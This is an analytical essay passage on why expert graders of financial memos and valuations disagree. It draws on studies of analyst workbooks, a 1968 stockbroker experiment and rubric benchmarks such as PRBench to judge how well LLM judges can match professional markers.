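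Differences between reports can account for only a small share of the variance in their grades. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that only about a quarter of a performance rating reflects the employee's performance. *Examining rater and occasion influences in observational assessments* found a similar share in ratings of 299 medical students. Raters accounted for well over half of the variance, and occasions for less than a fifth. The published figures imply that a second rating by the same rater would raise reliability only from 0.24 to 0.27, while a rating by a second person would raise it to 0.39. Different students had different raters, so the study could not separate a rater's general severity from their reactions to particular students.

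*Noise* tentatively suggests that lasting personal reactions usually cause more disagreement than differences in severity. It also accepts that variation is welcome in matters of taste, such as film reviews. Calling a difference in investment style "noise" therefore assumes that the difference is unwanted.

### Three memos and three analysts

In this invented example, three analysts grade three memos out of 100. The value investor looks for companies priced below their worth, the growth investor for companies that can expand quickly, and the credit analyst for borrowers that can repay. The Alder memo covers price, assets and debts carefully but includes little about growth. The memo on Birch, a software company, gives good evidence about the company's market but little about its cash or what lenders would recover. The memo on Cedar, a chain of clinics, covers all of these topics.

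| Memo | Value investor | Growth investor | Credit analyst | Memo's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 78 | 66 | 66 | 70 |
| Birch | 56 | 80 | 56 | 64 |
| Cedar | 76 | 82 | 70 | 76 |
| Grader's average | 70 | 76 | 64 | 70 |

The growth investor's average is six points above the overall average, and the credit analyst's is six points below it. Subtracting six points from each of the growth investor's grades and adding six to each of the credit analyst's removes the difference in severity between them.

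| Memo, severity removed | Value investor | Growth investor | Credit analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 78 | 60 | 72 |
| Birch | 56 | 74 | 62 |
| Cedar | 76 | 76 | 76 |

The growth investor and the credit analyst were 12 points apart on Cedar, but the correction removes that gap. The value and growth investors were 24 points apart on Birch and are still 18 apart, because they want different things from the memo. The correction also reveals a disagreement about Alder. The growth investor and the credit analyst both gave it 66, but that was the growth investor's lowest grade and slightly above the credit analyst's average.

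Nine grades are far too few for a trustworthy estimate, but they illustrate how the equation works. The standard formulas give a variance of 8 for the report, 8 for severity, and 84 for reactions and occasions combined, which can't be separated because nobody marked a memo twice. The average of the three analysts' grades has a relative reliability of 0.22 and an absolute reliability of 0.21, so removing severity would barely improve this panel's reliability.

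Severity matters more if the analysts divide the memos between them. If the growth investor grades only Birch and the credit analyst grades only Cedar, Birch leads 80 to 70, but after adjusting for severity, Cedar leads 76 to 74.

An estimate of severity also depends on which memos the analysts grade. If most of the memos were like Birch's, the value investor would give low grades on average and would look severe. Adding points to those grades to correct for the apparent severity would remove part of a real difference in style.

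LLM judges differ in severity too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared several judges with human markers on essays from ENEM, Brazil's national school exam, scored from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge marked 30 points above the humans and the most severe 189 points below them. All the correlations were between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer choosing a judge by correlation would not have noticed the 219-point spread. The most severe judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that Krumdick and colleagues found too generous with financial spreadsheets. A severity correction based on one kind of document could therefore shift scores in the wrong direction on another.

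If the correct answers are known, a developer can compare a judge's answers with them instead of with other graders' answers. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) does this with ten-item checklists and defines leniency as the judge's average total minus the correct one. Leniency does not measure accuracy, because a judge that wrongly passes one item and wrongly fails another has a leniency of zero.

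### Missed errors, disliked conclusions and disliked methods

The disagreements that remain after removing severity can have different causes. Suppose the Alder memo warns that the company's biggest customer may leave, but its valuation assumes the customer will stay. One analyst notices the contradiction and fails the memo on the recommendation criterion, while the other misses it and passes the memo. The second analyst has made an error, and showing them the two passages should settle the disagreement.

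A disagreement about thesis concerns the company. An analyst who thinks plastic will replace cardboard may fail the memo on this criterion because "buy" looks like bad advice, even though the criterion covers only whether the recommendation follows from the memo's own valuation and risks. The same analyst might pass an equally well-argued memo about clinics.

A disagreement about style is about method and carries over from one company to the next. A value investor may object that the memo relies on forecast growth and leaves out what Alder's factories would sell for. This investor could agree that Alder is worth $500 million and still want a different argument for that valuation.

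The effects of thesis and style both belong to the reaction part of the variance equation, because they persist when the analyst marks the memo again. A developer could separate them with two altered versions of the memo. The first reverses the recommendation but keeps the argument equally strong, which should change the marks of an analyst reacting to the thesis. The second keeps the recommendation but changes the valuation method, which should change the marks of an analyst reacting to the style.

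Style also influences thesis, since people with different approaches to investing can draw different conclusions about the same company. *Why Don't We Agree?* (Cookson and Niessner, 2020) measured this among investors on a social media platform, using their posted opinions and stated approaches, such as technical or fundamental analysis. About half of the disagreement was between approaches (47.7% in an earlier draft, Cookson and Niessner, 2016). The rest was among investors who shared an approach, which the paper attributes to differences in information. Analysts grading the same memo share much of their information, so style might explain more of their disagreement, but the investors in the study were judging companies, not memos.

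Two analysts can also hold different theses without either being careless. *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise* describes the lens model, a method that separates inconsistent use of evidence from the limits of the evidence. The facts in the memo may not show whether Alder's biggest customer will stay. Each analyst could then reach their own view consistently and still disagree with the other.

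### One figure, several causes

Suppose two analysts agree on 16 of 20 criteria. If they disagree only because of random, independent mistakes, a perfect judge would agree with each of them about 89% of the time, according to the ceiling formula. If they instead belong to two consistent schools, like the two camps in the previous section, a judge might follow one school or guess on the four disputed criteria. The table shows the expected agreement in each case.

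| Cause of the disagreement | What the judge does | Agreement with first analyst | Agreement with second analyst | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Marks every criterion correctly | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| Two schools | Copies the first analyst | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Two schools | Guesses on the disputed four | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A developer who published only the average would report almost the same figure for all three judges. Separate figures for each analyst would identify the judge that copies but would not distinguish the perfect judge from the one that guesses.

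Severity can produce the same numbers if the second analyst is simply stricter and the judge's standard falls halfway between the two analysts' standards. The disputes would then all go in the same direction, but four random disputes would also do that one time in eight.

The cause of disagreement matters when the developer decides whether to hire more analysts. If the disagreement comes from random mistakes, a majority vote among more analysts gives a more accurate target. If it comes from two schools of thought, the majority depends on which school has more members on the panel.

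### Telling the causes apart

More marking can distinguish these cases. Each analyst can mark the memo again after enough time has passed to forget the first marks, and a second analyst of each style can mark it too. The table shows how often the marks would match under three causes, each of which produces 80% agreement between the original two analysts.

| Cause | Same analyst again | Two analysts of the same style | Two analysts of different styles |
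|---|---|---|---|
| Slips that change each time | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Fixed personal mistakes | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Two consistent schools | 100% | 100% | 80% |

Analysts who make different mistakes each time they grade agree with their own earlier marks no more often than with anyone else's. An analyst who misreads a term in the rubric will repeat the mistake, but other analysts with the same style will not make it. Real panels will usually show a mix of these patterns.

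A developer could compare styles using the method in *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023), which studied people rating offensive posts and unsafe chatbot conversations. The method divides the agreement within a group by the group's agreement with everyone outside it. A ratio near 1 means that group membership makes little difference. Using the raw percentages in the table, the ratio is 1.25 for the two schools and 1 for the other causes. If agreement is low both within and between groups, the raters may find the task hard.

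Prabhakaran and colleagues then shuffle the group labels many times to see how often chance would produce an equally strong result. This test needs a reasonably large panel. Six analysts can form two groups of three in only ten ways, so shuffling would reproduce even a perfect split between value and growth investors about one time in ten.

Written reasons help detect mistakes that repeat marking cannot. Suppose all the growth investors on a panel learned to count the sale of a warehouse as ordinary profit. They would agree with one another and disagree with the value investors, so the mistake would look like a difference between two schools of investing. Their written reasons would show that the dispute was about an accounting fact, which could be settled by checking the accounts.

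In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 pairs of sentences by whether the first sentence supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. Annotators could choose more than one label and wrote a reason for each. At least a month later, they judged whether all the reasons, including their own, made sense. They upheld 88.6% of their own. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 once the researchers removed the labels that annotators no longer defended.

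Some of the original disagreement was therefore error, but much of it remained, with annotators still defending an average of 1.5 different labels per pair. Keeping only the labels that at least two of the other three annotators accepted raised alpha to 0.69. That filter can remove a sound minority view as easily as a mistake, so the higher alpha is not evidence that the remaining labels are better.

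The study cannot show that every withdrawn label was a slip. The annotators saw one another's reasons before judging their own, so colleagues may have persuaded some of them to change their minds. An analyst might also defend a real mistake a month later. A developer who repeated the exercise with memos could ask analysts to re-mark alone before showing them their colleagues' reasons.

### Style as an excuse

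A critic could object that calling a disagreement a matter of style excuses poor work. For example, a growth investor who skips the notes on Alder's debt can claim that debt matters less in growth investing. After the work is graded, someone can find a similar justification for almost any disagreement.

If the analysts' styles are real, a colleague who knows them should be able to predict which criteria the analysts will dispute. Suppose the colleague names four of the 20 criteria before either analyst sees the memo. Someone choosing at random would name exactly the four disputed criteria once in 4,845 attempts, and at least three of them in about 1.3% of attempts. But vague criteria attract disputes whatever the graders' styles, so the colleague could do well just by picking those. The colleague should therefore also predict which analyst will pass each criterion.

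*Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test. Technical and business experts scored about 300 product ideas on qualities such as technical validity and market size. LLM judges then predicted an expert's score for an idea after seeing up to nine past scores, either from that expert or from others. For most qualities, the judges predicted better when they had seen the expert's own scores.

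Some of this advantage could come from severity, because a judge can tell from a few past scores whether an expert tends to mark low. Hirota and colleagues also measured what share of each expert's top half the judge placed in its own top half, which largely removes the effect of severity. The table shows the results for judges that had seen nine scores. Random choice would give about 50%.

| Quality | Judge saw other experts' scores | Judge saw this expert's scores |
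|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 59% | 64% |
| Technical validity | 46% | 62% |
| Innovativeness | 68% | 56% |
| Competitive advantage | 66% | 64% |
| Need validity | 61% | 62% |
| Market size | 49% | 67% |

The expert's own history greatly improved the judge's predictions on technical validity and market size, which suggests lasting personal standards there. It made little difference on three other qualities and made the predictions worse on innovativeness. The paper concludes that the experts are individually consistent, but it reports no case of an expert scoring the same idea twice. Because it tracks individuals rather than named styles, a mistake that an expert makes consistently would help the judge's predictions as much as a style would.

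Even a successful prediction does not show that both sides are defensible, because analysts who never read the notes to the accounts would also be predictable. On the Alder rubric, differences in style could justify disagreement over the discount rate or the evidence for 6% growth, but not over whether last year's revenue matches the audited accounts.

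## Professionals valuing the same company or deal independently

Independent valuations show how far apart analysts are when each does the work alone. Grades of a shared memo do not show this, because the graders have all read the same facts and arguments. Independent valuations also show what happens if a developer uses one analyst's financial model as the answer key and marks everyone else's against it.

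### From a discount rate to a share price

The usual discount rate in a company valuation is the weighted average cost of capital, or WACC. It is the yearly return that the company's shareholders and lenders require, weighted by how much capital each group provides:

$$\text{WACC} = \frac{E}{V}\,(r_f + \beta \times \text{ERP}) + \frac{D}{V}\,r_d\,(1-t)$$

Here $E$ is the value of the shares, $D$ is the debt and $V$ is their sum. The risk-free rate, $r_f$, is what a safe government bond pays. The equity risk premium, ERP, is the extra return investors want for holding shares in general, and beta, $\beta$, measures how strongly this company's shares move with the market. The last term includes the interest rate on the debt, $r_d$, reduced by the fraction $t$, the tax rate, because interest lowers the company's tax bill.

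Suppose shareholders provide 75% of Alder Packaging's capital and lenders provide 25% at 6% interest. With a risk-free rate of 4.5%, a beta of 1.2 and a premium of 5%, the shareholders require a 10.5% return. With a tax rate of 25%, the debt costs 4.5% after tax. Alder's WACC is then 9%, the rate in the memo.

To keep the valuation simple, ignore the memo's years of 6% growth and suppose that Alder will produce $30 million of cash next year, growing at 3% a year for ever. Analysts call this long-run rate terminal growth ($g$), and normally apply it only after the years they forecast in detail. The company's value is

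$$\frac{\text{next year's cash flow}}{\text{WACC} - g} = \frac{30}{0.09 - 0.03} = 500$$

or $500 million. Subtracting $125 million of debt leaves $375 million for the shareholders. If there are 10 million shares, each is worth $37.50. This is the implied share price, which an analyst compares with the market price to decide whether the shares are cheap.

Small changes in WACC have a large effect on the implied price. If a second analyst sets WACC at 10.47% and changes nothing else, the company is worth $402 million and the implied price falls by 26%, to $27.66. The price falls by a larger percentage than the company's value because the debt stays the same. Lowering terminal growth from 3% to 2% instead would reduce the price by 19%.

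### Marking analysts against each other

The gap of 1.47 percentage points in that example is the median gap between real analysts in *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*. Lu and colleagues had 1,001 valuation workbooks that practising analysts built for commercial work. According to the supplier, each took between 3 and 30 hours to build. For 65 companies, the collection included two or three workbooks by different analysts, 137 in all. The researchers used each of these workbooks in turn as the answer key for the others on the same company.

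They compared nine quantities: revenue in each of the next two years, the implied share price, WACC, the risk-free rate, the equity risk premium, beta, the tax rate and terminal growth. A revenue forecast passed if it was within 5% of the key, a WACC within half a percentage point, and an implied share price within 10%. The other quantities had their own tolerances. A workbook's score was the share of quantities that passed.

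There were 158 such comparisons, counting each pair of workbooks once in each direction. The main result uses the 108 in which the two workbooks had at least three quantities in common. Their median score was 0.33, and 92.6% of them scored below 0.70. The researchers then widened all the tolerances together.

| Tolerances | Price must be within | WACC must be within | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
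| Standard | 10% | 0.5 points | 0.33 |
| Doubled | 20% | 1 point | 0.50 |
| Tripled | 30% | 1.5 points | 0.67 |
| Quadrupled | 40% | 2 points | 0.80 |

Even with the widest tolerances, a third of the comparisons scored below 0.70. At that width, the test would accept any price from $22.50 to $52.50 when the answer key is $37.50, so it would be of little use for telling a good valuation from a bad one.

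The 108 comparisons amount to only about 54 separate pairs of workbooks, because swapping the key and the answer hardly changes the score. That is still enough to show that low scores were common.

### Where the analysts differed

The next table lists the results for eight of the nine quantities. Its counts include some comparisons that the main result excludes because they have too few shared quantities.

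| Quantity | Comparisons | Within standard tolerance | Within triple tolerance | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-free rate | 82 | 66% | 90% | 0.36 points |
| Next year's revenue | 43 | 47% | 60% | not given |
| Equity risk premium | 86 | 42% | 81% | 1.14 points |
| Tax rate | 100 | 32% | 66% | 3.85 points |
| Beta | 96 | 27% | 67% | 0.32 |
| Terminal growth | 30 | 27% | 47% | 1.00 point |
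| Implied share price | 34 | 24% | 53% | 25% |
| WACC | 122 | 13% | 56% | 1.47 points |

Lu and colleagues conclude that analysts agree less the more a quantity depends on judgment rather than on something they can look up. The ends of the table support this, since the risk-free rate comes from the bond market and the share price depends on every assumption in the model. The order in between depends partly on the tolerances. Tripling them moves next year's revenue from second place to fifth and lifts WACC out of last place. WACC's pass rate is only 13% partly because its tolerance is half a point, while the typical gap is about a point and a half.

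Disagreement about WACC also reflects disagreement about its inputs. For Alder, a median-sized gap in beta would move WACC by 1.2 percentage points, one in the equity risk premium by 1.0, one in the risk-free rate by 0.3 and one in the tax rate by less than 0.1. If these gaps were unrelated, they would typically combine to about 1.6 points, close to the 1.47 the researchers found. Analysts seem to calculate WACC from its inputs rather than pick a round number. In 120 professional workbooks, only 12% of the WACCs were multiples of half a point, compared with 40% of those from AI agents.

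The median score of 0.33 mainly describes disagreement about discount rates, because about 82% of the comparisons in the table concern WACC or one of its inputs and only 6% concern the implied price. Two analysts who choose different betas will probably fail on WACC as well, so a workbook can lose two marks for one disagreement. The evidence about final valuations comes from only 17 pairs of workbooks. Their implied prices differed by a median of 25%, and by 107% at the 90th percentile, though with so few pairs the latter figure depends on one or two companies.

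Analysts also agreed only modestly on which companies are riskier, with a rank correlation of 0.38 between their WACCs across companies. AI agents' rates had correlations of 0.36 to 0.42 with the reference analysts' rates, and a second analyst would have matched the reference no better. A developer who didn't have the human figure might conclude that the agents were poor at judging risk. If the analysts' departures from a common ranking are unrelated, the square-root formula gives a ceiling of about 0.62 for any model's correlation with the reference analysts.

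### Dates, purposes and mistakes

Two workbooks on the same company may differ because the analysts made them at different times. The risk-free rate gives some idea of how much this matters, because two analysts who use the same bond on the same day will get the same number. A third of the comparisons of this rate were outside the tolerance, so those analysts must have worked on different dates or chosen different bonds.

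Lu and colleagues repeated the audit using only models based on accounts from the same financial year. The median score across the remaining 42 comparisons was still 0.33, so the age of the accounts is unlikely to explain the main result. The match is approximate because two analysts can use the same annual accounts many months apart, while interest rates and share prices change every day.

The paper also reports that none of the 14 price comparisons from the same financial year were within 10%. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the 14 must be seven pairs of workbooks, each counted in both directions. A pass rate of 24% on all 34 price comparisons means that eight passed. Fourteen separate pairs, counted in both directions, would account for 28 of the 34 and leave only six that could have passed. If the true pass rate were 24%, all seven pairs would fail about one time in seven.

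Differences in purpose are harder to rule out as a cause of the disagreement. Analysts built some of these workbooks for deals and others to follow a company's shares. A buyer of a whole company may include savings from merging it with another business, while an analyst who follows the shares may value the company as it stands. Both valuations could be right for their purpose. The paper acknowledges that its workbooks differ in date, forecast horizon, purpose and quality, but does not separate the effects of these differences from those of legitimate choices.

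Some of the disagreement could also come from mistakes. In another part of the same study, 55 people built models from identical inputs, and the researchers scored the models out of 100. Senior analysts averaged 88.3, junior analysts 66.0 and finance students 43.2. Of the completed models, 55% of the juniors' and 17% of the seniors' had at least one serious structural fault, such as a balance sheet that didn't balance. The supplier of the commercial workbooks says each passed an internal review, but the researchers did not independently check the analysts' credentials. If the collection mixes strong and weak analysts, some of its low scores come from comparing a sound model with a faulty one.

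The paper says that its audit does not determine which workbook is correct. The audit still shows that one analyst's numbers make a poor answer key, because a key that would give most other professionals failing grades is a poor one whoever is right. But the paper also describes the variation among professionals as "real" and "meaningful", which the audit can't establish. Someone would have to read the paired workbooks and judge whether each analyst had good reasons.

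A professional wouldn't necessarily score 0.33 on an existing benchmark, because the audit uses one simple tolerance rule, while a benchmark's rubric usually also covers structure, sources and calculations on which analysts would agree. The audit's criticism applies to the rubric lines that reward closeness to one person's forecast or valuation.

A cleaner comparison would use the 55 participants' valuations. They made 165 attempts at 47 tasks, so three or four people typically valued the same company from the same accounts, on the same date and for the same purpose, and any remaining differences would come from the people. The comparison would still cover only listed companies, where analysts can see roughly what others think from the market price. A private company like Alder has no market price, so independent valuations could differ more.

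### Two stockbrokers and 128 invented companies

*Analyzing the Expert Judge* (Slovic, 1968) removed the differences in date and purpose by asking two stockbrokers with about three years' experience to rate 128 invented companies. The brokers judged how likely each company's share price was to rise substantially in the next 6 to 12 months, from 1 (strong recommendation not to buy) to 9 (strong recommendation to buy).

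The first broker, Broker A, chose the 11 pieces of information in each description, including the company's near-term prospects, dividend, earnings trend and recent share price movements. Each piece took one of two values, such as high or low, so 2,048 different companies were possible. Slovic chose a balanced set of 128 to estimate how each piece of information affected the ratings. The brokers took the descriptions home and spent four or five minutes on each company.

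Broker A had recommended Broker B for the study because the two chose stocks in similar ways, but their ratings had a correlation of only 0.32. Broker A was also more generous, averaging 5.62 to Broker B's 3.96 on the nine-point scale. The published figures imply that their ratings of the same company typically differed by nearly three points, and that the difference in their averages accounts for about a third of the average squared difference. This estimate uses a standard deviation of about 1.95 for Broker B's ratings, which follows from the paper's table of effects. The paper's text gives 2.96, which is probably a misprint.

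The table shows how much each broker's average rating changed when one piece of information went from its worse value to its better one.

| Information | Change in Broker A's rating | Change in Broker B's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Near-term prospects | 2.17 | 1.11 |
| Price relative to earnings | 1.64 | 1.68 |
| Quarterly trend in earnings | 1.49 | 0.42 |
| Yearly trend in earnings | 0.11 | 2.11 |
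| Trend in profit margin | 0.36 | 1.40 |

The brokers treated the share's price relative to earnings almost identically. But Broker A nearly ignored the yearly trend in earnings, which mattered more to Broker B than anything else. So the same company could look attractive to one and poor to the other, although neither had misread a fact.

Broker A called himself a technical analyst, who relies on charts of price and trading volume. Broker B considered himself more of a fundamentalist, who relies on the accounts. Slovic found that Broker A did use the charts more, once combinations of signals were counted. But the largest differences in the table concern earnings and prospects. If a developer had recruited these two brokers to represent the two styles, the labels would have been a poor guide to where they disagreed.

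Information whose effect depends on other information is also hard to score with a rubric. Four of the 11 pieces of information affected Broker A's ratings only in combination with others. He preferred a high dividend when profit margins were falling, because it compensated for weak earnings, but a low one when margins were rising, because a growing company should be reinvesting its money. A criterion that rewarded a high dividend would match his judgment on half of the companies and contradict it on the rest. If each criterion had to make sense on its own, the rubric would have to combine dividend and margin in a single criterion.

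### Consistency within one person

Neither broker rated a company twice, so the experiment did not measure their consistency directly, but it does give a lower estimate. Formulas based on how each broker used the information accounted for about 79% of the variation in Broker A's ratings and 85% in Broker B's. The rest includes slips, changes of mind, and any complicated but consistent habits that the formulas missed.

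Even if all of the rest were inconsistency, it would explain little of the disagreement. Correcting the correlation of 0.32 for that much random error gives

$$\frac{0.32}{\sqrt{0.79 \times 0.85}} \approx 0.39$$

Even if these brokers had been perfectly consistent, two of them would still have disagreed about most of what makes a share attractive. In the variance equation, most of their disagreement came from severity and lasting reactions, and only a small part came from the occasion. Having each broker rate the companies again and averaging that broker's ratings would therefore not have brought them much closer together.

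The experiment's obvious weakness is that it had only two brokers. Another pair might have agreed far more, and the companies were sketches with none of the detail of a real report. The brokers also gave all their ratings within three weeks, so the figures do not show whether they would have used the information in the same way a year later. Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman (1972), in *Analyzing the use of information in investment decision making*, applied a similar analysis to investment decisions. They asked readers to treat their experiment as an illustration of the method and not as a finished investigation, because of limits in the people and cases they had studied. The same caution applies to the earlier experiment, which shows that two consistent professionals can disagree this much but not how often this happens.

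The audit of valuation workbooks provides even less evidence about consistency, since no analyst in it valued the same company twice. The closest substitute is the range of prices within one workbook, but that measures the analyst's stated uncertainty, and an analyst could publish a wide range and still reach the same central value every time. About a third of the 1,001 workbooks use more than one valuation method, and a similar share contain a table of prices under different assumptions. In 39 comparisons between analysts who valued the same company, the range between one analyst's lowest and highest prices included the other's price 54% of the time, with a margin of error of about 15 points either way.

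### Published forecasts and insurance prices

Public forecasts offer much larger samples because many analysts forecast the same listed company's earnings. Researchers use the spread of these forecasts to measure disagreement. Lu and colleagues cite one such study, by Diether, Malloy and Scherbina (2002), as earlier evidence that professionals differ.

The spread of public forecasts is a less direct measure than the audit or the experiment, because the forecasts aren't independent. Analysts can read one another's figures and hear the same guidance from the company, which would make their forecasts more similar. Forecasts that analysts haven't updated widen the spread without any difference of opinion. Analysts who agree on earnings can also disagree widely on value. If two analysts both expect Alder to earn $2.50 a share, but one thinks the shares are worth 15 times earnings and the other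 11 times, they value the shares at $37.50 and $27.50.

Such forecasts also don't show whether an analyst is consistent. An analyst who raises a January forecast in March could be responding to news since then or reading the same facts differently.

The insurance audit described in *Noise* avoided these problems by having underwriters, who decide the price of insurance, price the same case files separately. Their prices differed far more than the company's executives had expected. The comparison with investing is limited, though, because underwriters at one insurer set prices for the same company, which doesn't want a customer's premium to depend on which underwriter sets it. Two funds that value Alder differently are risking their own money on their own views and have no reason to want their valuations to match.

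### Different values, similar grades

All of these studies compare conclusions, but an analyst who grades a memo has to decide whether somebody else's work is good enough. The analyst who would have used 10.47% for Alder may still accept 9% as reasonable and may think the memo defends it well, so disagreement about values does not translate directly into disagreement about grades.

The connection depends on how tolerant the graders are. Suppose each analyst has a preferred WACC for a company and passes the criterion "the discount rate is reasonable" if the memo's rate is close enough to it. The second column below comes from the audit and shows how often analysts would accept each other's rates. The third column is an estimate of how often two analysts would give the same mark to another analyst's rate, assuming that preferred rates follow a bell curve with the median gap of 1.47 points.

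| Analysts accept rates within | They accept a colleague's rate | Two of them agree about a third analyst's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 13% | 71% |
| 1.5 points | 56% | 55% |
| 3.74 points | 90% | 87% |

The differences in preferred rates are the same in every row, but agreement between the graders ranges from 55% to 87%. Very strict graders agree fairly often because they both fail nearly everything, and very tolerant graders agree fairly often because they both pass nearly everything. Agreement is lowest when the tolerance is about as wide as the typical gap between analysts, because many rates then fall inside one grader's range and outside the other's.

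The wording of the criterion can change the result again. If it were "the memo justifies its discount rate with evidence", both graders could judge the argument without considering which rate they prefer. In the study by Lu and colleagues, experts who marked the same work against written standards agreed 89.4% of the time, although analysts building models separately had matched on only about a third of their numbers. This shows that analysts can agree closely on marks even when they differ widely on values. The two figures measure different things on different material, so the gap between them is not an estimate of how much a rubric helps.

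Two analysts could also agree on a value of $37.50 a share for Alder and still fail each other's memos, because one assumed high growth and a high discount rate and the other assumed low figures for both.

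## Experts marking the same work criterion by criterion

A rubric breaks the question of whether a report is good into smaller questions that graders may find easier to agree on. Several research groups have asked professionals to mark the same AI-written work against the same criteria, and have compared LLM judges with them. Agreement between the professionals ranges from moderate to almost perfect, partly because the studies measured it in different ways.

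### Answers to questions in finance and law

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) contains 600 questions in finance and 500 in law, collected from 182 professionals. Contributors in finance needed a master's degree, the CFA charter (a qualification for investment analysts) or at least six years' experience. Each question has 10 to 30 yes-or-no criteria, which had to contain all the information a grader would need and be objective enough for most readers to agree on the mark. One question asks how a bank could keep enough easily sold assets to satisfy its regulator if government bonds came under stress and lenders demanded more collateral. Two of its criteria are whether the answer gives the formula for the bank's liquidity ratio and whether it lists at least three numerical warning signs.

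Two experts and three LLM judges then marked the answers that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave to 101 of the questions. At the benchmark's average of 17.6 criteria per question, each grader would have given about 3,500 marks. The table shows kappa and macro F1, which averages agreement on passes and agreement on fails. Each judge's figures are averages over the two experts.

| Grader compared with an expert | Kappa | Macro F1 |
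|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |

Akyürek and colleagues conclude that the two best judges agree with the experts about as well as the experts agree with each other, and they use o4-mini because it costs less. The gap between 0.603 and 0.589 is about one standard error even if all 3,500 marks are independent, so it is no reason to prefer the judge to a second expert.

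The experts' kappa and macro F1 also conflict. On any set of yes-or-no marks, macro F1 can't be higher than the midpoint between kappa and 1. The judges' figures stay within this limit, but the paper reports a macro F1 of 0.813 for the experts, whose limit is 0.795. Averaging both figures over tasks or fields would not remove the conflict, so either one figure is wrong or the two come from different marks. If the macro F1 is right, the experts' kappa was at least 0.626, and they agreed with each other more than any judge agreed with them.

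The best judges were close to the experts whether the kappa between experts was 0.589 or 0.626. At 0.589, the ceiling on a judge's kappa with an expert is between 0.59 and 0.77, depending on how much the criteria vary in difficulty. If graders make independent mistakes and passes are about as common as fails, o4-mini was right on an estimated 89% of criteria and an expert on 88%. At 0.626, the estimates are 88% for o4-mini and 90% for an expert.

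The paper pools finance and law and gives no separate figure for finance, so 0.589 does not measure how well financial analysts agree. The experts marked chat answers, which are much shorter than a memo and often do not end in a recommendation to invest.

### Analysts marking research reports

The study by Luan and colleagues is closer to the work of an investment firm. Its reports answer questions that people had asked a Chinese financial research service, such as which of two medical companies is the better investment. The three human graders were financial analysts with backgrounds in securities research and about ten years' experience each. They marked 4,052 items, each pairing one report with one yes-or-no criterion. LLMs wrote the criteria after reading the reports. The criteria covered readability and insight, as well as completeness and whether the report followed instructions.

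The analysts' mean kappa across three pairs was 0.622, with a range of 0.569 to 0.678. The judges' mean kappa with an analyst was 0.694, which is within the ceiling's range of 0.62 to 0.79. However, if the paper's counts are right and its published average is wrong, the analysts' own kappa would also be about 0.69.

The paper also contains enough information to compare the judges with one another and with themselves.

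| Graders compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| One LLM judge, two runs | 94% |
| Two different LLM judges | 90% |
| An LLM judge and an analyst | 85% |
| Two analysts | 81% as reported, 84.5% from the paper's counts |

The 94% comes from a separate test in which one model marked 6,625 criteria three times, and the 90% follows from the number of items on which all three judges agreed. If the changes between runs are random, a judge departs from its usual mark on about 3 criteria in 100, so instability explains little of its disagreement with the analysts. The judge's marks varied most often on criteria about insight (10.0% had at least one differing mark in three runs) and least often on those about following instructions (6.9%). The study reports no repeat marking by the analysts, so readers can't tell how many of their disagreements were momentary mistakes.

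The paper's abstract gives a more impressive figure, 98.67% agreement between the two panels, but this covers only the items on which the three analysts were unanimous and so were the three judges. It leaves out 29% of the items, including every one on which an analyst dissented, so it shows that the panels rarely contradict each other on easy criteria.

The three kappas could differ because two of the analysts share an approach and the third does not, or just as easily because some analysts marked more carefully than others. Analysts who marked 93%, 89% and 86% of criteria correctly, with independent mistakes, would produce the same kappas. Three graders give only three pairwise kappas, so a separate accuracy for each grader is enough to fit them exactly. A study would need more analysts, or a record of how each one invests, to find a difference in approach.

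### An audit against a consensus

In the study of financial models by Lu and colleagues, three people independently marked 460 cases, using the rubric for the 23 items that an LLM scores. The paper describes them as expert annotators but does not give their credentials in its account of the audit. Each item has three possible marks. On the item for a model's range of values, for example, a single target price earns 0, a range earns 1, and a range that draws on several valuation methods and leads to one recommendation earns 2.

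The experts gave the same mark 89.4% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.85. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, matched the experts' consensus on 86.7% of cases, with a weighted kappa of 0.81. It marked 7.1% of cases too high and 6.2% too low. Lu and colleagues conclude that the judge is nearly as close to the consensus as the experts are to each other.

That comparison favors the judge too much, because a consensus is easier to match than one person's marks. It is fairer to ask how often a fourth expert would match the consensus. With yes-or-no marks, if experts who agree 89.4% of the time make independent mistakes, each is right about 94% of the time, and a fourth expert would match the majority at about the same rate. If they disagree only on cases where everyone is guessing, a fourth expert would match the majority 89% of the time. The judge's 86.7% is below both figures, but the margin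 of error is about three points either way, so the judge might equal an expert under the second assumption, though not under the first. These estimates are rough, because the real marks had three levels and the paper does not explain how the consensus was reached.

The judge's agreement with the consensus was lower on items that need more judgment.

| Type of item | Cases | Judge matches consensus | Weighted kappa |
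|---|---|---|---|
| Close to mechanical | 140 | 91.2% | 0.87 |
| Assumptions | 180 | 85.0% | 0.79 |
| Valuation | 140 | 82.9% | 0.75 |

The paper compares this decline with the one it found when analysts valued companies independently. The resemblance is suggestive, but the table does not report agreement between the experts. The judge may be worse at valuation, or the experts may disagree more about it, which would make their consensus less reliable. If the experts had guessed on about a third of the valuation cases, even a perfect judge would have matched their majority on only 83%, and that much guessing is compatible with their overall agreement of 89.4%. The researchers could not separate the two explanations because they received only summary statistics, not individual marks. The summary is also slightly inconsistent, since the three groups average 86.2%, not 86.7%.

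The rubric's design may help explain why these experts agreed so well. They checked whether growth rates were tied to something outside the model, such as the company's own guidance, not whether the rates were right. The level of the discount rate, which caused so much disagreement in the independent valuations, is scored by a numerical rule instead of one of the 23 items, so the experts in the audit never had to judge whether 9% was too low.

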